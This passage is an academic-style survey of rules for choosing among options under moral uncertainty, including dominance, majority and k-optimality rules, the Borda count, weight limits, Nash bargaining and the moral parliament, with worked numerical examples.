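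Even if Nissan-Rozen's explanation is correct, it doesn't give an agent a reason to reject dominance, which makes no such comparisons. But it would make the weakness of dominance harder to fix, because the agent couldn't weigh the theories against each other when they disagreed.

*Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) challenges unanimity more directly, arguing that an agent can sometimes be right to choose an option that every theory ranks lower. Its example is FROBO, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. FROBO can deal with a fire in only one of two rooms. The left room contains scarce insulin that many diabetics may need, and the right room contains an unconscious patient.

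FROBO considers two theories. Act utilitarianism judges each action by its consequences. Two-level utilitarianism follows established rules where they exist and calculates consequences where they don't. It has a rule in favour of saving the patient but no rule about the insulin. Both theories score the left room higher:

| | Left room: insulin | Right room: patient |
|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism's score | 1 | 0 |
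| Two-level utilitarianism's score | 4 | 3 |
| Adjusted credence in act utilitarianism | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Adjusted credence in two-level utilitarianism | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| Weighted total | 2.2 | 2.61 |

The initial credences are 0.6 in act utilitarianism and 0.4 in two-level utilitarianism. Because FROBO has little computing power, its calculations of consequences are unreliable, so Szabo and Modgil multiply the credence behind each calculated score by 0.1. They leave the credence behind the rule-based score unchanged, then rescale the credences for each room to add up to 1. For the left room, both scores are calculated, so the credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4. For the right room, only the act-utilitarian score is calculated, so the credence in two-level utilitarianism rises to about 0.87. FROBO therefore chooses the right room, although the left room ranks higher under both theories.

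Szabo and Modgil prove that this can happen with a broad class of methods for combining theories if context can change the credences separately for each action. They see it as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. In their illustration, women applying to the University of California, Berkeley, had a higher admission rate than men in each department but a lower rate overall, because more of them applied to departments that admitted few people. They conclude that the violation of the Pareto principle exposes a weakness in methods that ignore context and isn't itself a problem.

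However, the result depends on an arbitrary choice of zero. Adding 1 to both of act utilitarianism's scores changes nothing that an act utilitarian cares about, since the left room is still better by 1. But the totals become 2.8 for the left room and 2.74 for the right, which reverses FROBO's choice. If the credences were the same for both rooms, the extra point would raise both totals equally and the choice would stay the same. At Berkeley, by contrast, the admission rates and the numbers of applicants are facts, so choosing a different zero can't reverse the overall result.

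Szabo and Modgil are right that FROBO shouldn't trust a poor forecast. But an unreliable forecast is a reason to change the scores, not the probability that each theory is true. The case for saving the insulin assumes that the blockade will continue. If FROBO accounts for the chance that it will end soon, the expected benefit of saving the insulin falls, and act utilitarianism may favour the patient. The theories would then no longer all favour saving the insulin, and FROBO could save the patient without violating the Pareto principle.

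Dominance reasoning fails if an agent's choice affects which possibility is true. For example, a student might prefer not to have studied whether she passes her exam or fails it, but that doesn't justify not studying, because studying makes her more likely to pass. FROBO could have this kind of reason to go against both theories only if its choice of room affected which theory was true, and entering the right room doesn't make two-level utilitarianism any more likely to be correct.

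## Weaker rules that restore a ranking, and what they assume

When no option dominates another, an agent can drop the requirement of unanimity and instead let a majority of theories decide, overlook small losses, or look for a compromise. Each of these rules gives a verdict in many of these cases, but needs an assumption that dominance doesn't, such as how many votes each theory gets or how much a loss under one theory matters compared with a gain under another.

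### Majorities of theories

The favour relation replaces unanimity with a majority. Corne and Knowles, following a proposal by Drechsler and colleagues, define it as favouring option s over option t if s is better on more objectives than t is. If one plan is better according to seven of ten theories and another is better according to the other three, neither plan dominates, but the favour relation ranks the first higher. It assumes that every theory counts equally, however large or small its gains and losses.

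Majorities can lead in a circle. Corne and Knowles give four options with scores on six objectives, where lower is better:

| Objective | Option p | Option q | Option r | Option s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Second | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Third | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fourth | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Fifth | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Sixth | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Option p beats q on two objectives and loses on one. Likewise, q beats r and r beats s, both by two to one. But s beats p by three to two, so every option loses to another.

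An agent that follows the majority of theories through a series of choices can end up worse off under every theory. Suppose three theories rank four plans, from best to worst, as A D B C, B C A D and C A D B. An agent that starts with A will switch to C, because two of the three theories rank C higher. It will then switch to B and finally to D for the same reason, even though all three theories rank D below A.

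Drechsler and colleagues treat all the options in a cycle as equal. In the council's case, that would make A and D equal although A dominates D, so the agent has to remove dominated options first. Merging cycles can also leave every option tied. With three options and three unrelated theories, the chance of a cycle is 5.6%, and it rises to 8.8% with very many theories. A list of 50 options contains 19,600 groups of three, and any cycles that share an option merge into one tie. Corne and Knowles ranked 1,000 random sets of 50 options for each of several numbers of objectives from 5 to 20. The favour relation separated the options poorly, and did worse as objectives were added.

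Some proposed variants require an option to win on more than a minimum number of objectives. A higher threshold makes cycles rarer. If ten theories never tie and the agent overrules at most one of them at a time, a cycle must include at least ten options, because every theory has to be overruled at least once. But this rule leaves nearly as many pairs unranked as dominance does. With ten unrelated theories, it ranks 2.1% of random pairs, compared with 0.2% for dominance. With twenty, it ranks about one pair in 25,000.

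### Leaving theories out

Another method stays closer to dominance and checks whether an option would still be undominated if the agent had considered fewer theories. Following di Pierro, Corne and Knowles call an option k-optimal if k is the smallest number for which no rival dominates it on any set of k objectives. A lower k is better because the option remains undominated when more objectives are left out, whichever they are.

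Their example has three undominated options, again with lower scores being better:

| Option | Objective 1 | Objective 2 | Objective 3 | k | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| b | 2 | 2 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| c | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 7 |

Both a and b dominate c on objectives 1 and 2 alone, and a dominates b on objectives 1 and 3 alone. No other option dominates a on any pair of objectives, so a is 2-optimal and ranks first. An agent who might have included a false theory has some reason to care about 2-optimality, since her case for a doesn't depend on any one of the three theories.

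If no theory ranks two options equally, a rival dominates an option on some set of k theories exactly when at least k theories rank the rival higher. An option's k is therefore one more than the largest number of theories that rank any single rival above it. This makes k-optimality a version of the Simpson–Kramer method, which MacAskill and colleagues discuss. That voting rule selects the option whose largest defeat by a single rival is smallest.

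MacAskill and colleagues reject that method because raising one's credence in a theory can change the method's choice to an option that the theory ranks lower. In their example, a military commander has four plans for taking aid through enemy territory and divides her credence among five moral views. The method initially selects the plan to equip her soldiers with heavier weapons. She then hears new arguments for the view that most strongly opposes killing enemy civilians, and her credence in it rises from 1/16 to 1/4. The method now selects bombing an ammunition factory, which that view ranks below the heavier weapons. Hervé Moulin proved that this kind of reversal can occur under any voting rule that always selects an option with a majority over every rival when there is one. This is a serious fault in a rule for moral uncertainty because people often revise their credences.

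The number of possible values of k grows with the number of theories, so k-optimality does not collapse as the favour relation does. In Corne and Knowles's random sets, it always separated some options, and separated more as objectives were added. However, they knew of no efficient way to compute it and consider it unusable beyond about twenty objectives. When no theory has ties, counting each rival's wins avoids the slow computation.

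### Adding up ranks

Average ranking, which Bentley and Wakefield proposed, adds up an option's ranks on all the objectives, and the lowest total wins. An option that comes second on two objectives and fifth on a third gets 2 + 2 + 5 = 9. The last column of the table above gives the totals for a, b and c. Average ranking puts b ahead of c, while k-optimality ties them.

This is the same rule as the Borda count, a voting method from the eighteenth century. Under each theory, an option's Borda score is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. With n options and no ties, an option in place r has n − r options below it and r − 1 above it, so its score is n + 1 − 2r. Adding this over m theories gives

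m(n + 1) − 2 × (sum of ranks),

so the option with the lowest sum of ranks has the highest Borda score. Corne and Knowles prove a related result, that average ranking gives the same order as adding up an option's margins of victory over all its rivals.

MacAskill and colleagues recommend the Borda rule for theories that only rank options and give no magnitudes, with each theory's score multiplied by the agent's credence in it. In their example, a judge is confident that a defendant is innocent, but a crowd outside will riot if she acquits him. She can convict him, order a retrial or acquit him:

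| Theory | Credence | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A form of utilitarianism | 35% | Convict, retrial, acquit |
| Common-sense morality | 34% | Retrial, acquit, convict |
| A duty-based theory | 31% | Acquit, retrial, convict |

Each option is best under one theory, so dominance rules out none of them. Following her favourite theory would mean convicting an innocent man. A retrial has the highest weighted Borda score because no theory ranks it below second. It scores 0.68, compared with −0.08 for acquittal and −0.60 for conviction.

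Two general properties also support the Borda rule. More credence in a theory never makes the rule's ranking worse by that theory's standards, as it can under the Simpson–Kramer method. MacAskill and colleagues also want all options to tie if, for every pair, the agent thinks either option is equally likely to be better. H. P. Young proved that among rules that score options by their places in each ranking, only the Borda rule has this second property.

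But that property leads the rule to tie all three options when the agent divides her credence equally between the rankings A B C and C B A, although some people would choose B as a compromise. MacAskill and colleagues accept the tie, because favouring B would be a kind of aversion to risk. The tie is much harder to accept when theories do give magnitudes. Suppose one theory scores the options 10, 9 and 0, and the other scores them 0, 90 and 100. B is close to the best under both, but the Borda rule still ties it with A and C. MacAskill and colleagues therefore don't use the rule for theories that give magnitudes.

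The rule's result also depends on which other options are on the list. Suppose a flood council has 60% credence in theories that rank a levee above voluntary buyouts, and 40% in theories that rank the buyouts higher. With only these two plans, the levee wins. Someone then proposes the same buyouts with a pointless month's delay, which every theory ranks just below the original buyouts. The levee now scores 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4, while the original buyouts score 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and win. The council could prevent this by removing dominated plans before scoring. With twenty theories, though, the delay may well have some small advantage under one of them, and then the extra plan stays on the list and still reverses the choice.

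Average ranking nearly always produces an order, but the winner's advantage over the average option shrinks as unrelated theories are added. With ten options, the average place is 5.5. The winner's average place is about 3.4 under five theories, 4.5 under twenty and 5.0 under a hundred, so with a hundred theories the winner ranks only slightly better than a random option.

### Why success in search is not a moral argument

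Average ranking won most of the comparisons in Corne and Knowles's test of seven ways to select parents for new candidates. On the routing task, it came first in 19 of 20 settings, and failed only with twenty objectives and the strongest conflict between them. The table shows in how many of the five degrees of conflict each method did significantly better or worse than random selection:

| Objectives | Average ranking | k-optimality | Favour | Sum of scores |
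|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 better | 5 better | 5 better | 5 worse |
| 10 | 5 better | 4 better | 5 worse | 5 worse |
| 15 | 5 better | 1 better | 1 worse | 2 worse |
| 20 | 4 better, 1 worse | 2 worse | 5 worse | 2 worse |

These results are impressive for average ranking as a search method. But the experiment compared whole sets of trade-offs, so a method could do badly by concentrating on one kind of option. Corne and Knowles suggest that this is why the sum of scores did worse than random selection. The sum favours compromises near the middle of the Pareto front, which make up a shrinking part of the front as objectives are added.

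A morally uncertain agent has to choose one option and may want such a compromise, so what counts against the sum of scores in this experiment could count in its favour for her. The objectives were distances and delays, so the experiment could not show that an option that ranks well on average is more likely to be morally right. The favour relation's failure to separate options would still be a problem for her, because it would leave her unable to choose between them.

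### How many votes a theory gets

The result of a rule that counts theories depends on how the agent divides them up. In the flood example, the rights-based and fairness-based theories rank voluntary buyouts above the levee, and utilitarianism ranks the levee higher, so the favour relation ranks the buyouts first by two to one. But utilitarians disagree about whether welfare consists of pleasure, satisfied desires or a list of goods such as friendship and knowledge. If the council lists these as three theories and all three rank the levee higher, the levee wins by three to two, even though nobody's moral views have changed.

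Duplicate objectives never affect dominance, but they affect k-optimality and average ranking. If the agent lists objective 3 twice in the example with a, b and c, then c beats a on two objectives instead of one, and the two tie under k-optimality. Under average ranking, the duplicate changes the totals for a, b and c from 5, 6 and 7 to 7, 9 and 8, so c moves ahead of b.

Weighting votes by credence solves the simplest version of this problem. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, describe an agent who is 90% confident in utilitarianism and 10% in egoism, but divides the 90% equally among ten variants. If she follows her favourite theory, she follows egoism, since it has 10% and each variant has 9%. If she gives every theory one vote, utilitarianism gets ten of the eleven votes. Weighting the votes by credence gives utilitarianism 90% of the vote however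 she divides it, as long as the variants agree about the choice.

Weighting the vote by credence works only if the agent keeps a theory's total credence the same when she distinguishes more variants of it. If she has no idea how likely each theory is, she might give them all equal credence, and the result would again depend on how many she lists. A weighted vote also requires a number for each theory, whereas dominance required her only to decide which theories to take seriously. When the vote is close, a difference of a few percentage points can change the result.

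### Ignoring small losses

Counting rules treat a trivial loss and a catastrophe alike. An agent that knows the size of gains and losses can instead relax dominance by ignoring any loss below a tolerance. It may then switch from B to A if A is better by more than the tolerance under at least one theory and not worse by more than the tolerance under any. Suppose a change raises a plan's score by 5 under each of nine theories and lowers it by 0.1 under the tenth. With a tolerance of 1, the agent may make the change, though dominance would block it.

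The losses can add up over several decisions. Suppose there are ten theories and ten possible changes to a plan. Each change raises the plan's score by 5 under a different theory and lowers it by 1 under the other nine. A rule that tolerates losses of up to 1 would allow every change. After all ten, the plan's score under each theory has risen by 5 once and fallen by 1 nine times, so it is 4 points lower under every theory. With two theories and two such changes, it would be 4 points higher under both, so the danger grows as theories are added. The agent could avoid it by limiting the total loss under each theory over time, but then it would eventually use up its tolerance.

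A tolerance also only slows the loss of discriminating power. Suppose the differences between two random options are independent and normally distributed under each theory, and the agent ignores losses smaller than half a standard deviation. Each added theory then cuts the chance that a given option avoids any larger loss against the other by nearly a third. That chance is about 1 in 40 with ten theories and 1 in 1,600 with twenty, compared with 1 in 1,024 and 1 in a million for dominance.

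Like the tolerance for dropping objectives, this one requires a comparison between theories, even if each theory has its own tolerance in its own units. Absolute prohibitions make the comparison harder, because under a theory that forbids lying whatever the consequences, there may be no lie that counts as a negligible loss.

### Limiting the weights

An agent that accepts a change only if it raises the weighted total of the theories' scores under every possible set of positive weights is also applying dominance. Some of these sets give one theory nearly all the weight, so a single theory can block a change. The agent can exclude these extremes and require the total to rise only under the weights it considers reasonable.

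Suppose ten theories score options on a common scale, and a change gains 1 under nine theories and loses 1 under the tenth. Dominance says nothing. If the tenth theory has weight w and the weights add up to 1, the change in the total is

(1 − w) × 1 − w × 1 = 1 − 2w.

If no theory may have a weight above 0.3, this is at least 0.4, so the agent should make the change. The agent doesn't need exact weights, because all the weights it allows give the same result. The rule also can't produce a cycle, because the weighted total would have to rise at every step and still return to where it started.

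The example depends on the common scale. If one unit under the tenth theory is worth two under the others, the change loses 2 and the smallest possible gain in the total falls to 0.1. If it is worth three, the total can fall by 0.2, and the rule again gives no ranking. So the agent needs an intertheoretic comparison, though a rough one may be enough.

Even closely related theories may not provide a common unit. MacAskill and colleagues compare utilitarianism with prioritarianism, which gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. On both theories, saving two people in identical circumstances is twice as good as saving one, but using the value of saving a life as the common unit gives different exchange rates for different people. Suppose a drug gives a dying person nine more years, and the prioritarian theory values a life at the square root of its length. For a 16-year-old,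 the benefit is 9 on the utilitarian theory and √25 − √16 = 1 on the prioritarian one. For a 64-year-old, it is still 9 on the first but √73 − √64, or about 0.54, on the second. One prioritarian unit is therefore worth 9 utilitarian units in the first case and about 16.5 in the second, and neither theory provides a reason to choose one rate over the other.

Lockhart's shortcut of giving every theory's scores the same range can let a terrible option affect the choice between good ones. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, describe a grant-maker who is unsure whether animals matter morally:

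| Proposal | Utilitarianism for all species | Utilitarianism for humans only |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease of humans and animals | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

With equal credences and equal ranges, the disease project ranks first among the first three proposals. Adding the rat experiment stretches the first theory's range from 10 to 70, which shrinks the differences among the other proposals, and cash transfers rank first instead. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest measuring the spread only among undominated options. That excludes the rat experiment here, because cash transfers dominate it. With many theories it would exclude very little, since nearly every bad option is undominated.

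The limits also need a defence. In the example, a limit of 0.3 on each theory's weight still gives a ranking when one theory dissents, but not when two do. Two dissenting theories could have a combined weight of 0.6, and the total would then fall by 0.2. This holds whether there are ten theories or a hundred, so a fixed limit loses discriminating power as theories are added. The limit is also sensitive to duplicates, because splitting the dissenting theory into two gives it a combined limit of 0.6.

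A limit that shrinks as the list grows works much better. Suppose no theory may have more than twice an equal share of the weight, which means 20% with ten theories and 2% with a hundred. If all gains and losses are the same size, a change then passes as long as fewer than a quarter of the theories oppose it. Now suppose a change's gains under different theories are independent and normally distributed, with a mean and standard deviation of 1. With twenty theories, it passes in about 80% of cases under the shrinking limit and 3% under dominance. With a hundred, it passes in over 95% of cases under the limit and almost never under dominance. So adding theories doesn't have to weaken the agent's conclusions if the agent assumes that each new theory lowers the maximum weight any one theory can have.

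### Bargaining between theories

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt look for a compromise that doesn't need a common scale. They treat the theories as parties to a bargain and adapt a solution that John Nash proposed in 1950. Let uᵢ be an option's score under theory i, pᵢ the agent's credence in that theory, and dᵢ the score at the *disagreement point*, which represents what happens if the parties reach no agreement. The agent considers only options that are at least as good as the disagreement point under every theory, and chooses the one with the highest value of

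(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ × … × (uₘ − dₘ)^pₘ.

Multiplying one theory's scores by ten multiplies this product by the same factor for every option, so the choice of unit doesn't affect the ranking. Splitting a theory with 60% credence into two identical copies with 30% each doesn't affect it either.

Nash derived the version with equal exponents from four axioms. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) lists them: changing the units doesn't change the solution, no available option dominates the solution, parties in identical positions get identical results, and removing an option that wasn't selected makes no difference. Bargaining therefore still rules out dominated options and adds enough assumptions to choose among the rest.

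The Nash solution handles the divided budget well. When each theory valued only one cause, dominance couldn't rule out any way of spending the whole sum. If the disagreement point is that no cause gets anything, the Nash solution gives each cause a share equal to the agent's credence in its theory. An agent with 60% credence in a theory that favours deworming and 40% in one that favours soup kitchens would split the money 60 to 40. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness would typically give everything to one cause. Adding theories shrinks the shares but doesn't cause a deadlock.

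Kaczmarek and colleagues start from this proportional split. In their approach, each theory controls a share of the agent's resources equal to her credence in it, and the disagreement point is what happens if each share goes to that theory's favourite use. In one of their examples, Jane divides her credence equally between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism. One theory favours a fertility charity and the other a contraception charity. If f, c and b are the fractions of her money that go to fertility, contraception and bed nets against malaria, the scores are

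10f − 10c + 3b under total utilitarianism, and −10f + 10c + 3b under anti-natalism.

Splitting Jane's money between the first two charities scores 0 under both theories, because their effects cancel out. Spending it all on bed nets scores 3 under both, and this is the Nash solution. Dominance alone rules out the split, but it doesn't rule out giving everything to fertility, which scores 10 under one theory and −10 under the other.

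The main difficulty is choosing the disagreement point. Moral theories don't actually negotiate, so there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. The choice can decide everything, as the flood example shows. If the council has equal credence in the three theories and may use a lottery, the Nash solution is as follows, with scores for welfare, rights and fairness in that order:

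| Disagreement point | Scores there | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|
| Each theory's worst score among all three plans | 5, 2, 4 | Buyouts with probability 8/9, otherwise the levee |
| Each theory's worst score among the undominated plans | 6, 2, 4 | Buyouts with probability 2/3, otherwise the levee |
| The levee | 9, 2, 4 | The levee |
| Voluntary buyouts | 6, 8, 7 | Voluntary buyouts |

In the last two rows, the council keeps its default, as it would under the permission rule. Bargaining helps only when the disagreement point is bad enough for every theory to gain by leaving it, and with many theories, few real defaults are that bad. In the first row, the dominated plan with fines, which scores 5 for welfare, affects the result just by being on the list. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this against using the worst scores among all options as the disagreement point.

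The axioms are also open to dispute. Nakada and Nakamura (2025), in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*, explain that objections to the axiom about removing options led to alternatives such as the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes this solution as giving every party the same fraction of its largest possible gain. Under this solution, the council in the second row of the table would choose buyouts with probability 1/2 instead of 2/3. The rights-based and fairness-based theories have the same preferences between the two plans, so the Nash solution adds their credences, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution treats them as one party.

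Both solutions can also require the agent to toss a coin. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) objects that a rational decision-maker would randomize only between options she considers equally good, whereas the Nash solution can select a coin toss between two options when it would select neither outright. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise a similar worry about charity. The Nash solution ranks splitting a donation and using a weighted lottery to give all of it to one cause equally, but they doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy with the lottery.

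Without lotteries, an agent with many theories may get no answer. If the disagreement point is each theory's worst score on the list, an option that comes last under any theory has a product of zero. With ten unrelated options and twenty theories, an average of about 1.2 options never come last. With fifty theories, there are usually none, so every option ties at zero. A theory with a credence of 1% can reduce an option's product to zero, just as it can block dominance.

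The agent also has to decide how much to settle in one bargain. In another example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give her money to reducing extinction risk or to local homeless people. She has equal credence in two theories, which care most about different choices:

| Combination | Total utilitarianism | Common-sense morality |
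|---|---|---|
| Kill one, fund extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, fund extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, fund the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, fund the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny settles both questions together, the Nash solution is the second row, which follows each theory on the choice to which it gives more weight. If she settles them separately, the solution is to toss a coin for each, which has an expected score of 0 under both theories. Separate bargains can therefore lead to a policy that every theory ranks below an available alternative. Bargaining over everything at once would avoid this, but nobody can do that in practice.

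The 2019 draft tentatively concludes that bargaining is worse than at least one version of maximizing expected choiceworthiness. The published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, calls it an open question which of the two is better.

### A parliament of theories

Newberry and Ord develop a looser kind of bargaining that Nick Bostrom first suggested. The agent imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. The delegates negotiate, trade votes and then vote as if each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes. This gives even a large majority a reason to make concessions to small groups. The agent then simply takes the option with the most votes, so she never acts on an unlucky draw. (The imaginary delegates don't know this.)

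The negotiation is essential. Ecoffet and Lehman tested their vote-budget method, Nash voting, in which theories don't make deals. In a version of the trolley problem, the agent could push a man in front of a trolley, divert it with a switch or do nothing. Nash voting almost never chose the compromise of using the switch, because the theory with slightly more credence could impose its favourite option. Another method, which gives each theory's scores equal variance, chose the switch when the credences were fairly close.

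Newberry and Ord's parliament avoids the problem of counting theories, since ten variants of utilitarianism with nine delegates each have as many votes in total as one theory with ninety. But the delegates' majority preferences can still form a cycle. If a third of the delegates rank the options A B C, a third B C A and a third C A B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that voting on decisions separately can produce a series of decisions that every theory ranks below another available series. A single vote on all the agent's decisions would prevent this but be too complex to work out.

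The parliament is also hard to test, because its verdicts depend on what imaginary delegates would agree to. In one example, a diner has 40% credence that only human welfare matters and divides the rest among three views that object to eating pork, one of which also objects to clams. Newberry and Ord expect the delegates to agree on lentil curry, which few of them rank first but none strongly opposes. That seems plausible for four views and three dishes, but with twenty theories and hundreds of policies, two careful people could easily imagine the delegates striking different deals.

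### The costs compared

| Rule | What it needs beyond dominance | Can it cycle? | Effect of duplicate theories | As unrelated theories multiply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favour | A vote for each theory | Yes | More votes, unless weighted by credence | Cycles merge most options on a long list |
| k-optimality | A vote for each theory | Not on a fixed list | Can change the order | Still separates options, but coarsely |
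| Average ranking (Borda) | Votes or credences, and a fixed list of options | Not on a fixed list | More votes, unless weighted by credence | Ranks nearly all options, but by thin margins |
| Tolerance for small losses | A negligible loss for each theory | Yes | None | Falls silent, though later than dominance |
| Limited weights | A common scale and a defence of the limits | No | Can raise a theory's limit | Falls silent unless the limits shrink |
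| Nash bargaining | Magnitudes, credences and a disagreement point | Not with a fixed disagreement point | None, if they share its credence | May need lotteries to reach a decision |
| Moral parliament | Credences and rules for negotiating | Yes, across separate votes | None, if they share its delegates | Depends on the deals |

The first three rules use only each theory's ranking of the options, so better design can't remove their drawbacks. By Arrow's theorem, any such rule for three or more options that respects unanimity either produces cycles in some cases, lets other options on the list affect how it compares two, or always follows a single theory. The favour relation produces cycles, k-optimality and average ranking depend on the rest of the list, and My Favourite Theory follows one theory. To avoid all three problems, an agent has to know more about its theories than how they rank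 the options.
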